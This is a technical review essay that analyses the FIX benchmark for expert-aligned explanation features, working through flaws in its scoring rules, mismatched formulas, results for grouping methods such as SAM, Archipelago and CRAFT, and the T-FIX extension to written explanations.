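Averaging only over the labelled pixels would help wherever annotations exist. The true organs in the example would then score 1, the maximum, and the three overlapping groups would score 0.78. Extra background would also lower the score, because it would reduce a group's IoU without adding any pixels to the average.

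Even where coverage is complete, a method can get a perfect score without finding every expert feature. For example, the list of chest structures includes both the heart and the mediastinum, the space between the lungs that contains the heart. If the outlines follow the anatomy, a method that proposed every structure except the heart would still get a perfect score, because the heart's pixels would be in the mediastinum group, which scores 1, though a radiologist looking for an enlarged heart would notice that the heart group was missing.

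### Duplicates and new groups

One of the two strengths Jin and colleagues name for the FIXScore is that a method can't raise a perfect score by repeating its groups. The same holds for any score with a maximum, and there is no reason to inflate a score that is already perfect.

Near-copies of a high-scoring group can raise a pixel's FeatureAlign, contrary to the DebugML blog post's stronger claim that the design "prevents near-duplicate groups from inflating the score". If a pixel is in one group that scores 0.8 and another that scores 0.2, its FeatureAlign is 0.5. If the method then adds a near-copy of the better group, with one distant pixel changed, the copy also scores about 0.8 and the average becomes (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3, or 0.6. With nine near-copies it would be about 0.75. Exact copies don't count, because the set *Ĝ* contains each mask only once, but changing one pixel out of thousands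 makes a new mask.

A near-copy of the worse group would lower the average to 0.4, so researchers can't deliberately use copies to raise a method's score unless they know which of its groups the experts would prefer. Using the FIXScore in training would be the most direct way to find out, but Jin and colleagues ask researchers not to do this. Copies can still change the score by accident. A method that tends to outline the most conspicuous organ five times and everything else once will get a different score from a method that outlines each of the same structures once, although a surgeon would learn the same from both.

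The other claimed strength is that adding a new expert feature always raises the score if it doesn't overlap with the groups already proposed. This is correct for a true expert feature. In the example, organ A alone scores 0.40, and adding organ B brings the score to 0.60. But a method can't determine in advance whether a new group is an expert feature. If it adds 20 background pixels instead of organ B, the new group has an ExpertAlign of 0 and the score stays at 0.40. A new group without overlap raises the score only if its alignment is above zero, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

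Overlapping groups can lower the score even when they make sense. Suppose a method finds both organs exactly and also proposes half of organ A, perhaps because the organ's two halves matter for different reasons. That half has an IoU of 0.5 with organ A, so the score of each of its 20 pixels falls from 1 to 0.75, and the FIXScore falls from 0.60 to 0.55. Experts often think in parts and wholes, as with the safe and dangerous parts of the hepatocystic triangle, but a method loses credit for showing both unless the annotators outlined both.

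### Why IoU tests grouping

With annotations, the FIXScore depends on grouping. Single pixels score 0.02 in the example, although 60 of them lie on an organ that surgeons care about. If a method cuts an organ into *k* equal pieces, each piece has an IoU of 1/*k* with the organ, so the organ's contribution falls by a factor of *k*. Organ A contributes 40 as one group, 10 when cut into quarters, and 1 when split into 40 single pixels. On a full surgical frame of 307,200 pixels with three non-overlapping organs, single pixels would score about 0.00001.

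The score also depends on alignment. A group of the right size in the wrong place overlaps little with any organ, and a group that merges two organs is scored only against the one it matches better. IoU therefore tests both properties, except that it doesn't penalize background pixels.

The organ score tests grouping through its denominator. The union includes the organ's pixels that the group missed, so a group that leaves out most of an organ scores low even if every pixel in it is correct. The rules for politeness and cosmic maps divide by the size of the group itself, and related words or pixels that the group leaves out don't affect their scores.

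### Single words in the politeness dataset

The politeness rule averages the similarity of a group's words to each category in the lexicon and scores the group by the highest average. Suppose one word has a similarity of 0.9 to the centre of the apology category and 0.3 to the centre of the gratitude category, while another has 0.2 and 0.8. In separate groups, the words score 0.9 and 0.8, for an average of 0.85. In one group, they average (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55 for apology and (0.3 + 0.8)/2 = 0.55 for gratitude, so each word scores 0.55.

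Merging an apology with an expression of thanks lowers the score, which is reasonable, but merging two apologies doesn't raise it. If "sorry" and "apologies" have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the same centre, their average is 0.85 whether or not a method groups them.

This holds for any text. Write *s*(*w*, *c*) for the similarity of word *w* to centre *c*. For any group *ĝ*,

max over *c* of (1/|*ĝ*|) · Σ *s*(*w*, *c*) ≤ (1/|*ĝ*|) · Σ max over *c* of *s*(*w*, *c*), with both sums over the words *w* in *ĝ*

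The right side is at least as large as the left because each word can use its own best centre, whereas on the left all the words have to share one. If we multiply both sides by the size of the group and add up over all the groups in a partition, the left side becomes the partition's FIXScore and the right side becomes the FIXScore of single words, apart from the division by *d*. A partition can therefore at most match the score of single words.

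By the same argument, merging the groups of a partition never raises its score. Jin and colleagues tested words, phrases separated by punctuation, sentences and whole snippets, each made by merging units of the previous kind. The scores fell in that order, from 0.685 for words to 0.607 for whole snippets. They report that individual words "appear to be the most expert-aligned features", but of these four, words would have scored at least as high as the others on any data.

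The benchmark can't measure progress in grouping words, because its best partition leaves every word ungrouped. An expert might not mind seeing "sorry" alone, since the word is meaningful by itself, but the rule also gives no extra credit to a method that discovers that "my" and "apologies" belong together.

The score also penalises a method for leaving out words that have little to do with politeness. In "Sorry, I broke it, my apologies", suppose the similarities to the centre for apology are 0.9 for "sorry", 0.8 for "apologies", 0.4 for "broke" and 0.3 for each of the other three words, and no word is closer to any other centre. A method that proposes only "sorry" and "apologies", which is exactly the expert feature, scores 2 × 0.85/6, or 0.28, because the four words it left out get 0. That is lower than the score for proposing six single words or the whole message as one group, both of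 which get 0.50.

Overlapping groups can score above the bound, but the increase does not test grouping. Suppose a text has two words, "sorry" and "it", which score 0.9 and 0.3 and again share the same nearest centre. As separate groups, they give a FIXScore of 0.60. If a method proposes both "sorry" alone and the pair, the pair has an ExpertAlign of 0.6. "Sorry" then gets the average of 0.9 and 0.6, which is 0.75, "it" gets 0.6, and the FIXScore rises to 0.675. As with the background pixels around organ A, an irrelevant element scores higher when it shares a group with a relevant one.

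### Single pixels in the cosmic maps

For cosmic maps, ExpertAlign is Purity × Ratio. Ratio is the share of a group's pixels that are either void or cluster, and Purity is at most 1, so a group's size times its ExpertAlign is at most the number of void and cluster pixels in it. If we add up this product over all the groups in a partition and divide by *d*, the number of pixels in the map, the result is at most the share of the map that is void or cluster.

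Single pixels reach this ceiling exactly. A void pixel on its own is 100% void, so its Purity and its Ratio are both 1, and the same is true of a cluster pixel. Every other pixel has a Ratio of 0. No partition can beat this, including one that puts all the void pixels in one group and all the cluster pixels in another. (Overlapping groups can, by the same trick as before.)

The defence that worked for "sorry" doesn't work here, because a cosmologist wouldn't call a single dark pixel a void. The rule doesn't distinguish a method that has found a void from one that has listed its pixels.

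The rule also barely distinguishes good partitions from crude ones when clusters are rare. For a map of 100 pixels with 60 void pixels, one cluster pixel and 39 that are neither, the highest possible score is 0.61. Treating the whole map as a single group gives a Purity of 0.94 and a Ratio of 0.61, for a score of 0.57. Separating the cluster from the voids perfectly therefore raises the score by only 0.04.

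To test grouping, the score would need to penalize a group for what it leaves out. For the maps, one could join neighbouring below-average pixels into connected regions, then score each proposed group by its IoU with the best-matching region. For politeness, one could do the same, treating all the words in a message that belong to one lexical category as a region. Both changes would make implicit features nearly explicit and lose some flexibility. For example, the politeness rule would no longer give credit to an apologetic word missing from the lexicon.

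The supernova rule is harder to judge. A straight line fits any two readings exactly, so a group of two neighbouring readings always has a perfect fit. Its score then depends on the share of time steps that contain data, but the published formula is unclear about whether to count time steps only within the group's stretch or across the whole series. If only the group's stretch counts, two readings can get the maximum score and the rule doesn't test grouping. If the whole series counts, short groups score low and the rule favours long ones.

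### Two formulas that don't match the text or the results

Jin and colleagues write that an even mixture of void and cluster pixels has a Purity of 0, but their formula gives 0.5. The paper's examples show that they used the formula. In one example, a group that is 86.363% void and 4.546% cluster has an alignment score of 0.77891. The formula gives this group a Purity of 0.857 and a Ratio of 0.909, whose product is 0.779. A version that fell to 0 for even mixtures would give about 0.65. The benchmark is therefore more lenient towards mixed groups than its description suggests.

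The mismatch in the emotion dataset matters more. A single word is at distance 0 from itself, so its Relatedness is 0, and the printed formula gives it the maximum score of tanh(1), or about 0.76, whatever its Signal. If the formula were correct, no other set of groups, overlapping or not, could score higher than single words. It also wouldn't test single words for alignment, because "spellchecker" would score as high as "furious".

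But Jin and colleagues report an average of 0.118 for single words on this dataset. The printed formula should give each single word a score of 0.76, so it can't have produced that average.

The preprint doesn't resolve the difference. Its rule omits the tanh, so a single word should score exactly 1, but Jin and colleagues report 0.577. The ranking of the methods also changed between the two versions. Treating the whole comment as one group scored highest in the preprint, at 0.960, and lowest in the journal version, at 0.010. Single words moved from lowest to highest.

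Jin and colleagues have released their code, which can be checked to see which calculation produced the emotion scores. The benchmark relies heavily on *exlib*, a software package for explanation methods from the same laboratory, BrachioLab. Without that check, the emotion results are weak evidence about whether grouping words helps, because the two versions of the paper support opposite conclusions.

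## How are groups formed automatically, and how close do they come to experts' features?

Any method that divides an input into groups has to make choices that limit which expert features it can find. If the members of a group must be neighbours, no group can join "Sorry" at the start of a message to "apologies" at the end. If the groups form a partition, the heart and the mediastinum that contains it can't both be groups. The number of groups also matters, because cutting a surgical frame into 200 pieces will split the liver, while cutting it into two will merge the liver with something else.

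Jin and colleagues tested seven methods for grouping pixels. None of them uses the experts' outlines or scoring rules, so they form groups from the image itself or from a neural network's response to it.

### Cutting an image into regions

The simplest method cuts the image into a grid of equal patches and ignores what the image shows.

Quickshift and watershed produce superpixels, which follow the image's content. Quickshift treats each pixel as a point whose coordinates are its position and colour. It links each pixel to the nearest one in a more crowded part of this space, drops any link longer than a set distance, and makes each group of pixels that are still linked a region. Allowing longer links gives fewer, larger regions. Watershed treats the image as a landscape, usually one in which sharp changes in brightness form ridges. It floods the landscape from several low points and draws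 a boundary wherever water from two of them meets.

Both methods use only colour, brightness and position. A reflection of the camera's light could split a liver into two regions, and two organs of the same colour could end up in one region.

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a neural network that Meta released in 2023, has learned more about what counts as an object because it was trained on more than a billion outlines. A user can point at a spot in an image, and SAM outlines the object there. A program can also place a grid of points over the image and collect all the outlines. These may overlap, and they may leave parts of the image uncovered.

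### Joining regions

Regions like these are often too small, so other methods join them. Jin and colleagues' clustering method starts with quickshift regions and uses ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, to turn each region into a list of numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts regions with similar lists into a chosen number of clusters. Each cluster becomes one group, even if its regions are far apart, so the method could join two parts of a liver separated by an instrument.

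Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, join regions for a different reason. Their method, Archipelago, looks for regions that act together on a model's output. To test regions *i* and *j*, it runs the model with both visible, with only one visible, with only the other visible, and with neither. If the two regions contribute independently, then

f(both) − f(only *i*) − f(only *j*) + f(neither) = 0

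For the function *x*₁·*x*₂, the left side is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the two inputs interact. For (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2, it is 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0. So the test distinguishes two models that SHAP scores identically.

The result for one pair of regions can depend on which other regions are visible. With 50 regions, the other 48 can be visible or hidden in 2^48 (about 281 trillion) combinations. Archipelago tests each pair in only two of these, with all the other regions visible and with all of them hidden, and averages the squares of the two results. Tsang and colleagues assume that interactions are unlikely to require a mixture of visible and hidden regions. Since many of the altered images can be reused across pairs, testing every pair among 50 regions takes about 2,550 runs of the model. Testing every pair of pixels in a surgical frame would take about 94 billion runs, so Jin and colleagues again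 start from quickshift regions.

Archipelago then merges all pairs that share a member. Tsang and colleagues consider this reasonable because it makes explanations more compact, but it loses information. For *x*₁·*x*₂ + *x*₂·*x*₃, the right groups are {1,2} and {2,3}, but Archipelago returns {1,2,3}.

Merging can also go too far, because if most regions of an image interact at least slightly, a chain of pairs could join them all into one group. Someone therefore has to choose a cut-off or a number of groups. *H-Sets* (2026) presents a newer method for finding interacting sets and compares it with Archipelago, fixing the number of groups at five for both.

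### Concepts from inside a network

The methods so far work on one image at a time. ACE, which stands for Automated Concept-based Explanation, looks for regions that recur across many images of one class, such as police vans. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, set three requirements for the concepts it finds:

- **Meaningfulness:** an example of the concept means something on its own, and means much the same to different people.
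- **Coherency:** examples of the concept look similar to each other and different from examples of other concepts.
- **Importance:** the concept has to be present for the model to predict the class correctly.

Meaningfulness resembles expert alignment, but it concerns people in general rather than specialists. Importance has no equivalent in the definition of an expert feature.

ACE cuts each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 regions, to capture whole objects, their parts and their textures. It enlarges each region to the size of a full image and runs it through the network. It then groups regions that produce similar activity in a late layer into clusters, called concepts, and discards regions that fit their cluster poorly. Finally, it estimates each concept's importance by nudging the network's internal activity towards the concept and measuring the share of images for which this raises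 the class score.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's concepts on 30 people. Participants saw six image regions, five from one concept and one that didn't belong, and picked the odd one out. They were right 99% of the time when the five came from an ACE concept, and 97% of the time when the five came from a concept that people had labelled by hand. When participants described a concept in one word, a little over half of them on average chose the same word or a synonym.

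Some of the concepts were surprising. The most important one for basketball was the players' jerseys, not the ball. When Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the training photographs, 48 showed a jersey.

The tests used everyday photographs of things people recognise without training, such as wheels and jerseys, so they don't show whether ACE could find a hepatocystic triangle. How ACE removes outliers might also cause trouble in medicine. If only one photograph of a police van has grass in it, ACE discards the grass as unrelated to the class. An unusual and dangerous arrangement of ducts might be just as rare, and ACE could discard it too.

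Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, object that ACE divides images into pieces without using the model, so the pieces may not correspond to anything the model uses. Their method groups image locations by the network's activity at each one. The activity at each location in a group can be written as a combination of the activity at a few others in the group, and the locations don't have to be adjacent. In basketball photographs, the method found shirts, heads, the ball, and the floor or wall of the gym. The researchers say their main aim is to find the structures a model uses, rather than to match human concepts as closely as possible.

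CRAFT, the one concept method that Jin and colleagues tested, also works from the network's activity. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, cut rectangular crops out of many images and run each through the network, which gives a list of non-negative numbers for each crop. They stack the lists into a table *A* with one row per crop, and look for two smaller tables, *U* and *W*, that solve

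minimise ½ ‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖², with no negative entries in *U* or *W*

Each column of *W* is a pattern of activity that serves as a concept, and each row of *U* gives the amount of each concept in one crop. A crop can therefore contain several concepts, whereas ACE assigns each region to a single cluster. For the class "chain saw", the concepts appeared to be the engine, the blade, human heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks.

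If a concept seems to mix several things together, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and repeats the procedure on an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have blended the parts. It can also trace each concept back to the pixels in an image, which gives a separate heatmap for each one. When one network mistook a photograph of an astronaut on the moon for a shovel, the two main concepts CRAFT identified were dirt and what looked like ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

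Fel and colleagues found that the explanations also helped people predict a model's output in two of the three settings they tested. But they warn that concepts that make sense to people aren't necessarily the ones a model uses, so a method could describe a model correctly and still score badly on a benchmark of expert features.

### Surgical images and X-rays

The table gives the FIXScores for the three image datasets. Jin and colleagues included two simple baselines, one that treats the whole image as a single group and one that forms groups from randomly chosen pixels.

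| Method | Surgery | Chest X-rays | Cosmic maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image as one group | 0.465 | 0.215 | 0.548 |
| Random groups | 0.108 | 0.043 | 0.551 |
| Fixed patches | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.556 |
| Quickshift | 0.266 | 0.342 | 0.549 |
| Watershed | 0.281 | 0.145 | 0.559 |
| Segment Anything | 0.364 | 0.315 | 0.552 |
| Clustering | 0.284 | 0.263 | 0.552 |
| Archipelago | 0.327 | 0.215 | 0.554 |
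| CRAFT | 0.028 | 0.118 | 0.400 |

In surgery, treating the whole image as one group scores higher than every grouping method. This is mostly because of how the score is calculated. A whole-image group's score is the share of the frame covered by the largest labelled structure, which is 46.5% on average. Such a group doesn't locate any structure, so a surgeon would learn nothing from an explanation that pointed to it.

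The low scores are still partly due to the methods. If the labels cover most of the frame, a method that outlined each structure even moderately well would easily beat 0.465. No method here comes close to the 0.79 of the two people who outlined colons by hand.

Fixed patches score lower than random pixels in surgery, even though each patch is connected. This is probably because the patches are small. If a structure covers 46% of the frame and a group is a random eighth of all the pixels, their IoU is about 0.11, which is roughly what the random groups scored. Small patches can't reach that even if each lies entirely inside an organ. A grid of *n* equal patches cannot score more than *K*/*n* when there are *K* labelled structures, because the IoU of a patch with a structure is at most the share of the structure that lies in the patch, and these shares add up to 1 for each structure.

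With 64 patches, the limit would be 3/64, or 0.05, for the three surgical structures and 14/64, or 0.22, for the 14 structures in the X-rays. This limit alone could explain why patches scored three times as high on X-rays as in surgery, so the higher score is no reason to think that patches suit X-rays better.

Quickshift and watershed both group pixels based on the image's content, but on X-rays quickshift scored 0.342 and watershed only 0.145. The lungs are large areas of fairly even brightness, which may suit quickshift. Jin and colleagues write that quickshift also beats watershed in surgery, but in their results watershed is slightly ahead, at 0.281 to 0.266.

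SAM scored highest of the seven methods on surgical images and second highest on X-rays, which suggests that general training on objects transfers to medical images to some extent. It isn't clear whether SAM found the structures that people need training to see, because the published scores are averages over whole images and small structures hardly affect them. If the hepatocystic triangle covers 3% of a frame, finding it perfectly adds at most 0.03 to a partition's score.

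Joining quickshift regions raised the score in surgery from 0.266 to 0.284 with clustering and to 0.327 with Archipelago. On X-rays, it lowered the score from 0.342 to 0.263 with clustering and to 0.215 with Archipelago. Large joined groups could explain the difference, because the surgical frames have a few large structures, while the X-rays have 14 structures, some as small as a collarbone. Archipelago's score on X-rays is also almost identical to that of the whole image, as it would be if Archipelago had merged nearly all the regions into one. The match could be a coincidence, but Jin and colleagues could check by counting the groups.

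CRAFT's very low scores are the hardest to interpret. Its heatmaps show where a concept affects the network, and a network can recognise an organ from a small part of it. A heatmap that covers a tenth of the liver has an IoU of at most 0.1 with the liver. The concepts may also correctly describe a network that doesn't use organs at all. The FIXScore can't distinguish these explanations from a failure of the method, because it compares groups only with experts' features, not with the model.

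### Cosmic maps and supernovae

On the cosmic maps, the two baselines and every method except CRAFT scored between 0.548 and 0.559. Single pixels would reach the highest score any partition can get, so these results don't test whether a method can group pixels into a void or a cluster. The scores are close because every partition includes all the void and cluster pixels, so its score depends only on how it mixes the two. CRAFT scored 0.400, possibly because its groups left out part of the map, and pixels outside every group count as 0.

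(Jin and colleagues suggest that the scores look different partly because mass maps aren't natural images. Their other suggestion, incomplete coverage, doesn't explain why random groups do as well as quickshift.)

The methods differ most in the supernova results. Jin and colleagues either cut each series into equal slices, trying three slice sizes, or clustered segments of the series by their raw measurements.

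| Method | FIXScore |
|---|---|
| Whole series as one group | 0.015 |
| Random groups | 0.036 |
| Slices of 5 | 0.034 |
| Slices of 10 | 0.056 |
| Slices of 15 | 0.055 |
| Clustering | 0.262 |
| Archipelago | 0.257 |

Clustering scored almost five times as high as the best slices. Jin and colleagues conclude that larger slices are better, but slices of 15 did no better than slices of 10, and the whole series did worst. Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain clustering's advantage.

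One possible explanation is that clustering groups readings of similar brightness, which score well because they fit a flat line. If so, the clusters may not contain anything an astronomer would want to look at. An astronomer could settle this by checking whether a sample of the clusters marks the rise and fall of an explosion or only the quiet periods around it.

Jin and colleagues also say that their "neural baselines", clustering and Archipelago, do better than or nearly as well as the best method designed for each kind of data. This is clearly true for supernovae, but the clustering there used raw measurements rather than a neural network. On X-rays, where clustering did use a neural network, it scored 0.263, below quickshift's 0.342.

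### Words, phrases and topics

For text, Jin and colleagues compared words, phrases and sentences with groups from Archipelago and BERTopic, a program that converts text into embeddings and clusters similar items into topics.

| Groups | Politeness | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text as one group | 0.607 | 0.010 |
| Sentences | 0.611 | 0.012 |
| Phrases | 0.635 | 0.020 |
| Random groups of words | 0.648 | 0.030 |
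| Topic clusters | 0.668 | 0.091 |
| Archipelago | 0.677 | 0.053 |
| Single words | 0.685 | 0.118 |

Single words rank first on both datasets, but this isn't a finding about language, because the politeness rule guarantees that no partition can beat single words, and the emotion scores don't match the published formula.

The phrases also differ from those that linguists and psychologists study, because they are just the stretches of text between punctuation marks. "Sorry, I broke it, my apologies" has three phrases, but a long sentence without commas counts as one, however many grammatical units it contains. The low score of these phrases is therefore not evidence against using grammatical phrases as units of explanation.

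Random groups of words beat phrases on both datasets, probably because of group size again. If a program randomly divides a 30-word message among the 40 groups allowed for politeness, most groups will have at most one or two words, and small groups do well under this rule.

Topic clusters and Archipelago scored close to single words on politeness. These scores don't show whether the methods found real categories, such as apology or gratitude, or left most words in small groups. A direct test would compare each cluster with the message's words from one category of the politeness lexicon.

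Scores from different datasets can't be compared because each dataset has its own rule. For example, random groups of words score 0.648 on politeness, while quickshift, the best method for X-rays, scores 0.342. This doesn't mean that the random groups are closer to a linguist's knowledge than quickshift is to a radiologist's.

### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

Researchers can also form a group by computing a heatmap of the pixels that mattered to a model's prediction and keeping the brightest part. Because this group depends on the prediction, they can compare it with the signs of disease a radiologist would point to, instead of with whole organs.

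Saporta and colleagues (2022) made this comparison for seven heatmap methods in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. They also had other radiologists mark the same images to see how well people agree. All seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM, which computes its heatmap from a late layer of the network, was generally the best method. It fell furthest behind the radiologists on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes.

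These results fit the weaknesses of the FIX methods, since small and irregular structures are also hard to find by colour or texture. But a heatmap may differ from the radiologists' assessment either because it misrepresents what the network used or because the network used something other than the abnormality. In the second case, the heatmap correctly shows what the network used.

### Units inside networks

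Researchers have also looked for units inside networks that correspond to things people recognise. Vielhaben and colleagues describe an earlier method, Network Dissection, which compares single neurons with concepts that people have labelled in images. More recent work mostly uses sparse autoencoder features.

Ferrando and colleagues measured how well such features match regions of an image. They used a language model to describe each feature, and SAM 2, a newer version of SAM, to outline whatever matched the description. They then compared this outline with the region where the feature was active, using the five images that activated it most. The average IoU was between 0.20 and 0.23, depending on the model and on how they obtained the descriptions.

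That overlap is low, but several kinds of error contribute to it. The description may be wrong, SAM 2 may outline the wrong thing, or the feature may respond to only part of an object, such as the edge of a wing.

Wrong descriptions were part of the problem. Ferrando and colleagues examined 300 features for which two ways of writing descriptions gave very different overlaps. One way showed the language model the images that activated the feature most, with heatmaps over the active regions. For 125 of the 300 features, the model then described an animal when the feature responded to the background. For example, it described a feature for branches as "bird perched on a branch". Hiding the inactive parts of the images reduced such mistakes to 23 in one model and 19 in the other.

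The features may also be unstable. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that two sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points can learn substantially different dictionaries of features. A concept that matters to the user may be split over several features, mixed with other concepts, or missing.

Their solution is to use labels during training, so that the features in the resulting dictionary are already linked to classes. Each feature can be linked to some of the classes in the dataset, but the total number of links is limited. If an image of a Siamese cat activates 40 features and 30 of them are linked to the Siamese cat class, the agreement is 30/40 = 0.75. Training raises this agreement while still requiring the features to reconstruct the network's activity.

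This could be useful for expert features because it needs only a label for each image. The chest X-rays in FIX have diagnoses but no outlines by radiologists, so one could train such features on the diagnoses and then ask radiologists whether the active regions make sense. Stępień and colleagues used the everyday categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and Ferrando and colleagues also used ImageNet. Their results show that matching features to human categories is difficult even when anyone can recognise the categories. They are less informative about anatomy, where a feature could match a real structure that the person checking it doesn't know.

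### Features written as descriptions or code

The methods above all mark part of an input. In *Bridging Expert Knowledge and Automated Feature Engineering via Self-Evolution*, Khurana, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) look for features that a person could write down, which don't have to be parts of the input. Their method, FEST, produces descriptions, such as "inclusive language", and short programs, such as one that counts hashtags.

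One task is to tell a company's own social media posts from those of its competitors. FEST prompts a language model to suggest features that distinguish pairs of posts, one from the company and one from elsewhere. It merges suggestions that mean the same thing, which reduces more than 300 candidates to about 30 in each round. The language model then rates how likely each description is to apply to each post, while features written as programs compute their own values. FEST then trains a decision tree, which classifies posts by a series of simple tests, and drops features that have contributed little over the last three rounds.

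Khurana and colleagues compared the 20 best features for each of three companies with that company's official writing style guidelines. GPT-4o, a language model, rated how similar each feature was to each guideline from 0 to 10, and a guideline counted as covered if any feature scored at least 7. FEST covered 80% of the guidelines for Adobe, 69% for LG and 60% for Porsche. An earlier method, Felix, covered 53%, 54% and 0%.

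Felix's result for Porsche depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 5 instead of 7, both methods covered 60%. The percentages also suggest that each company had only about 10 to 15 guidelines, so one more match could change the result by several points. GPT-4o may also tend to count the features' wording as a match because it is closely related to GPT-4o-mini, which wrote them.

Coverage measures how many of the experts' features a method has found, which the FIXScore doesn't. But coverage doesn't penalize features that match nothing. Khurana and colleagues partly made up for this by asking experts to rate 15 of FEST's features for each of two brands. The average ratings for relevance, clarity and practical usefulness were all above 3.8 out of 5.

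FEST calls its collection of guidelines and company material the first dataset to pair experts' features with unstructured content such as text and images. FIX had already done this with surgeons' outlines, on a much smaller scale. The two benchmarks can't score each other's methods, because a FEST feature such as "inclusive language" is a concept that applies to a whole post rather than a mask marking which words belong to it.

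FEST can also start from the experts' guidelines and revise them. Compared with the original guidelines, the revised ones raised the classifiers' average accuracy by 11.7 percentage points for Adobe, 7.9 for LG and 6.2 for Porsche. Some of the gain came from adding new features, and some from making vague guidelines more precise. For example, "high-quality images" might become close-up shots of more than 1,000 pixels that show the product's texture.

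The revised version is easier to apply, but it may no longer be what the experts meant. A sharp photograph of a whole car is also a high-quality image, but it would fail the new test. Khurana and colleagues selected revisions that helped identify a company's posts, which doesn't ensure that the revisions preserve the meaning of its guidelines. To check this, the experts who wrote a guideline would have to read each revision and say whether they still accept it.

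## How does the idea carry over to explanations written in sentences?

When a language model explains its answer in a paragraph, no mask shows which part of the input the paragraph refers to. A model might write that a patient will probably develop sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, because she is 72 and has a fever. We can still ask whether a doctor would give those reasons, and *T-FIX* turns this question into a score. The benchmark keeps all six FIX datasets except the chest X-rays and adds two from emergency medicine, on sepsis and cardiac arrest.

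In written explanations, the low-level features are atomic claims, which are sentences that each state one fact and make sense on their own. Experts' knowledge takes the form of a list of criteria, such as "age 65 or over" for sepsis. A group is the set of claims in an explanation that relate to one criterion. The claims can come from different sentences, and one claim can belong to several groups. The evaluator forms the groups from the experts' list, whereas in FIX the method under test proposes them. The model under test therefore gets no credit for organising its evidence well.

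Prose also causes three difficulties. A model can state the same evidence twice in different words. It can also assert things that aren't in the input, whereas a mask can only select what is there. And some evidence counts only in combination. For example, the SIRS checklist for sepsis requires at least two abnormal signs out of four (temperature, heart rate, breathing and white blood cells), so a fever alone doesn't meet it.

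### From a paragraph to a score

An invented explanation might read, "The patient is at high risk of sepsis. She is 72, with a temperature of 38.9 °C, a heart rate of 115 and high glucose, and she probably caught an infection in her nursing home." The language model GPT-5-mini carries out each of the four stages.

It first splits the paragraph into atomic claims, six in this example. It then removes any claim that the input doesn't support or that doesn't help to explain the prediction. Next, it collects the remaining claims related to each of the experts' criteria. Finally, it labels how well each group matches its criterion (1 for complete, 0.5 for partial, 0 for none). The labels in this table are plausible values for the example.

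| Claim | Kept? | Criteria and labels | Claim's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is at high risk of sepsis | No, repeats the prediction | | 0 |
| She is 72 | Yes | Age: complete | 1 |
| Her temperature is 38.9 °C | Yes | SIRS: complete | 1 |
| Her heart rate is 115 | Yes | SIRS: complete; shock index: partial | 1 |
| Her glucose is high | Yes | | 0 |
| She probably caught an infection in her nursing home | No, speculation | | 0 |

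The shock index is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure, so a heart rate without a blood pressure only partly matches it. Glucose is on none of the experts' lists for sepsis. An earlier version of the paper counts removed claims as zeros in the average to penalise unsupported statements, so the explanation scores 3/6, or 0.5. Leaving them out would give 3/4.

The researchers added the grouping stage later, after the medical experts objected to scoring each claim separately. Under separate scoring, the temperature and the heart rate would each have partially matched SIRS, and the explanation would have scored 2/6, or 0.33. This problem arose because the first stage split a sentence that contained both signs. In one of the benchmark's own examples, a single claim that mentions both fever and a high heart rate gets full marks.

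Grouping handles repetition less well. If the explanation also said "The patient is elderly", that claim would join the age group and probably score 1, raising the total from 3/6 to 4/7. A cardiologist who reviewed the results complained of two nearly identical claims about the regularity of a heartbeat.

A weak claim can also score well because of the other claims in its group. If GPT-5-mini put the glucose reading in the SIRS group and still labelled the group complete, the glucose claim would score 1. It might instead label the group partial, since the definition of "partial" includes groups that contain noise, and then the two good claims would lose half their credit. The researchers found that GPT-5-mini put too few claims in each group, so they encouraged it to include more, which makes it more likely that weak claims will be grouped with good ones.

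### Why a claim takes its best score

The heart rate in the example belongs to two groups, with scores of 1 and 0.5, and it gets the higher one. If *K*[*i*] is the set of criteria whose groups contain claim *i*, then

ClaimAlign(*i*) = max over *k* in *K*[*i*] of ExpertAlign(*k*)

The FIXScore of Jin and colleagues would average the two and give 0.75. Averaging guards against methods that propose every possible mask, but a model that writes an explanation can't do the equivalent, since the list of criteria is fixed and the evaluator forms the groups. Here, averaging would penalise the model because a fact that fully supports one criterion also has some bearing on another.

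*T-FIX* defends the maximum with four conditions on *f*, the function that combines a claim's scores:

1. If any of the scores is 1, the result is 1.
2. Adding a score that is no higher than the current result never lowers the result.
3. A single score is left as it is.
4. The result is never higher than the highest score.

The mean fails the first two. For scores of 1 and 0, it is 0.5 even though one criterion matches completely. Adding the 0 also lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

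Only the maximum satisfies all four conditions. By condition 3, combining the highest score with nothing else gives that score. Adding the other scores one at a time never lowers the result, by condition 2, so the final result is at least the highest score. By condition 4, it can't be higher.

The proof has a gap because it assumes that one may start with the highest score. Consider a function that returns 1 if any score is 1, and otherwise returns the first score in the list. It satisfies all four conditions, but for the list (0, 0.5) it returns 0, while the maximum is 0.5. Adding a fifth condition, that the order of the scores makes no difference, closes the gap. This requirement is harmless, since a claim's criteria have no natural order. The fifth condition also makes condition 1 unnecessary, because the proof never uses condition 1.

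### Who wrote the criteria

The researchers first gave OpenAI's o3 a description of each task and some examples, and asked it to search the literature and list the criteria an expert would consider, with citations. They started with a language model to avoid relying too heavily on any one expert's view. Ten experts then revised the lists over at least two rounds for each task. They could add, remove or change criteria until they thought their peers would accept the list. The experts left about 90% of o3's criteria unchanged. The final lists have 78 criteria in total, from 6 for the maps of cosmic matter to 19 for politeness.

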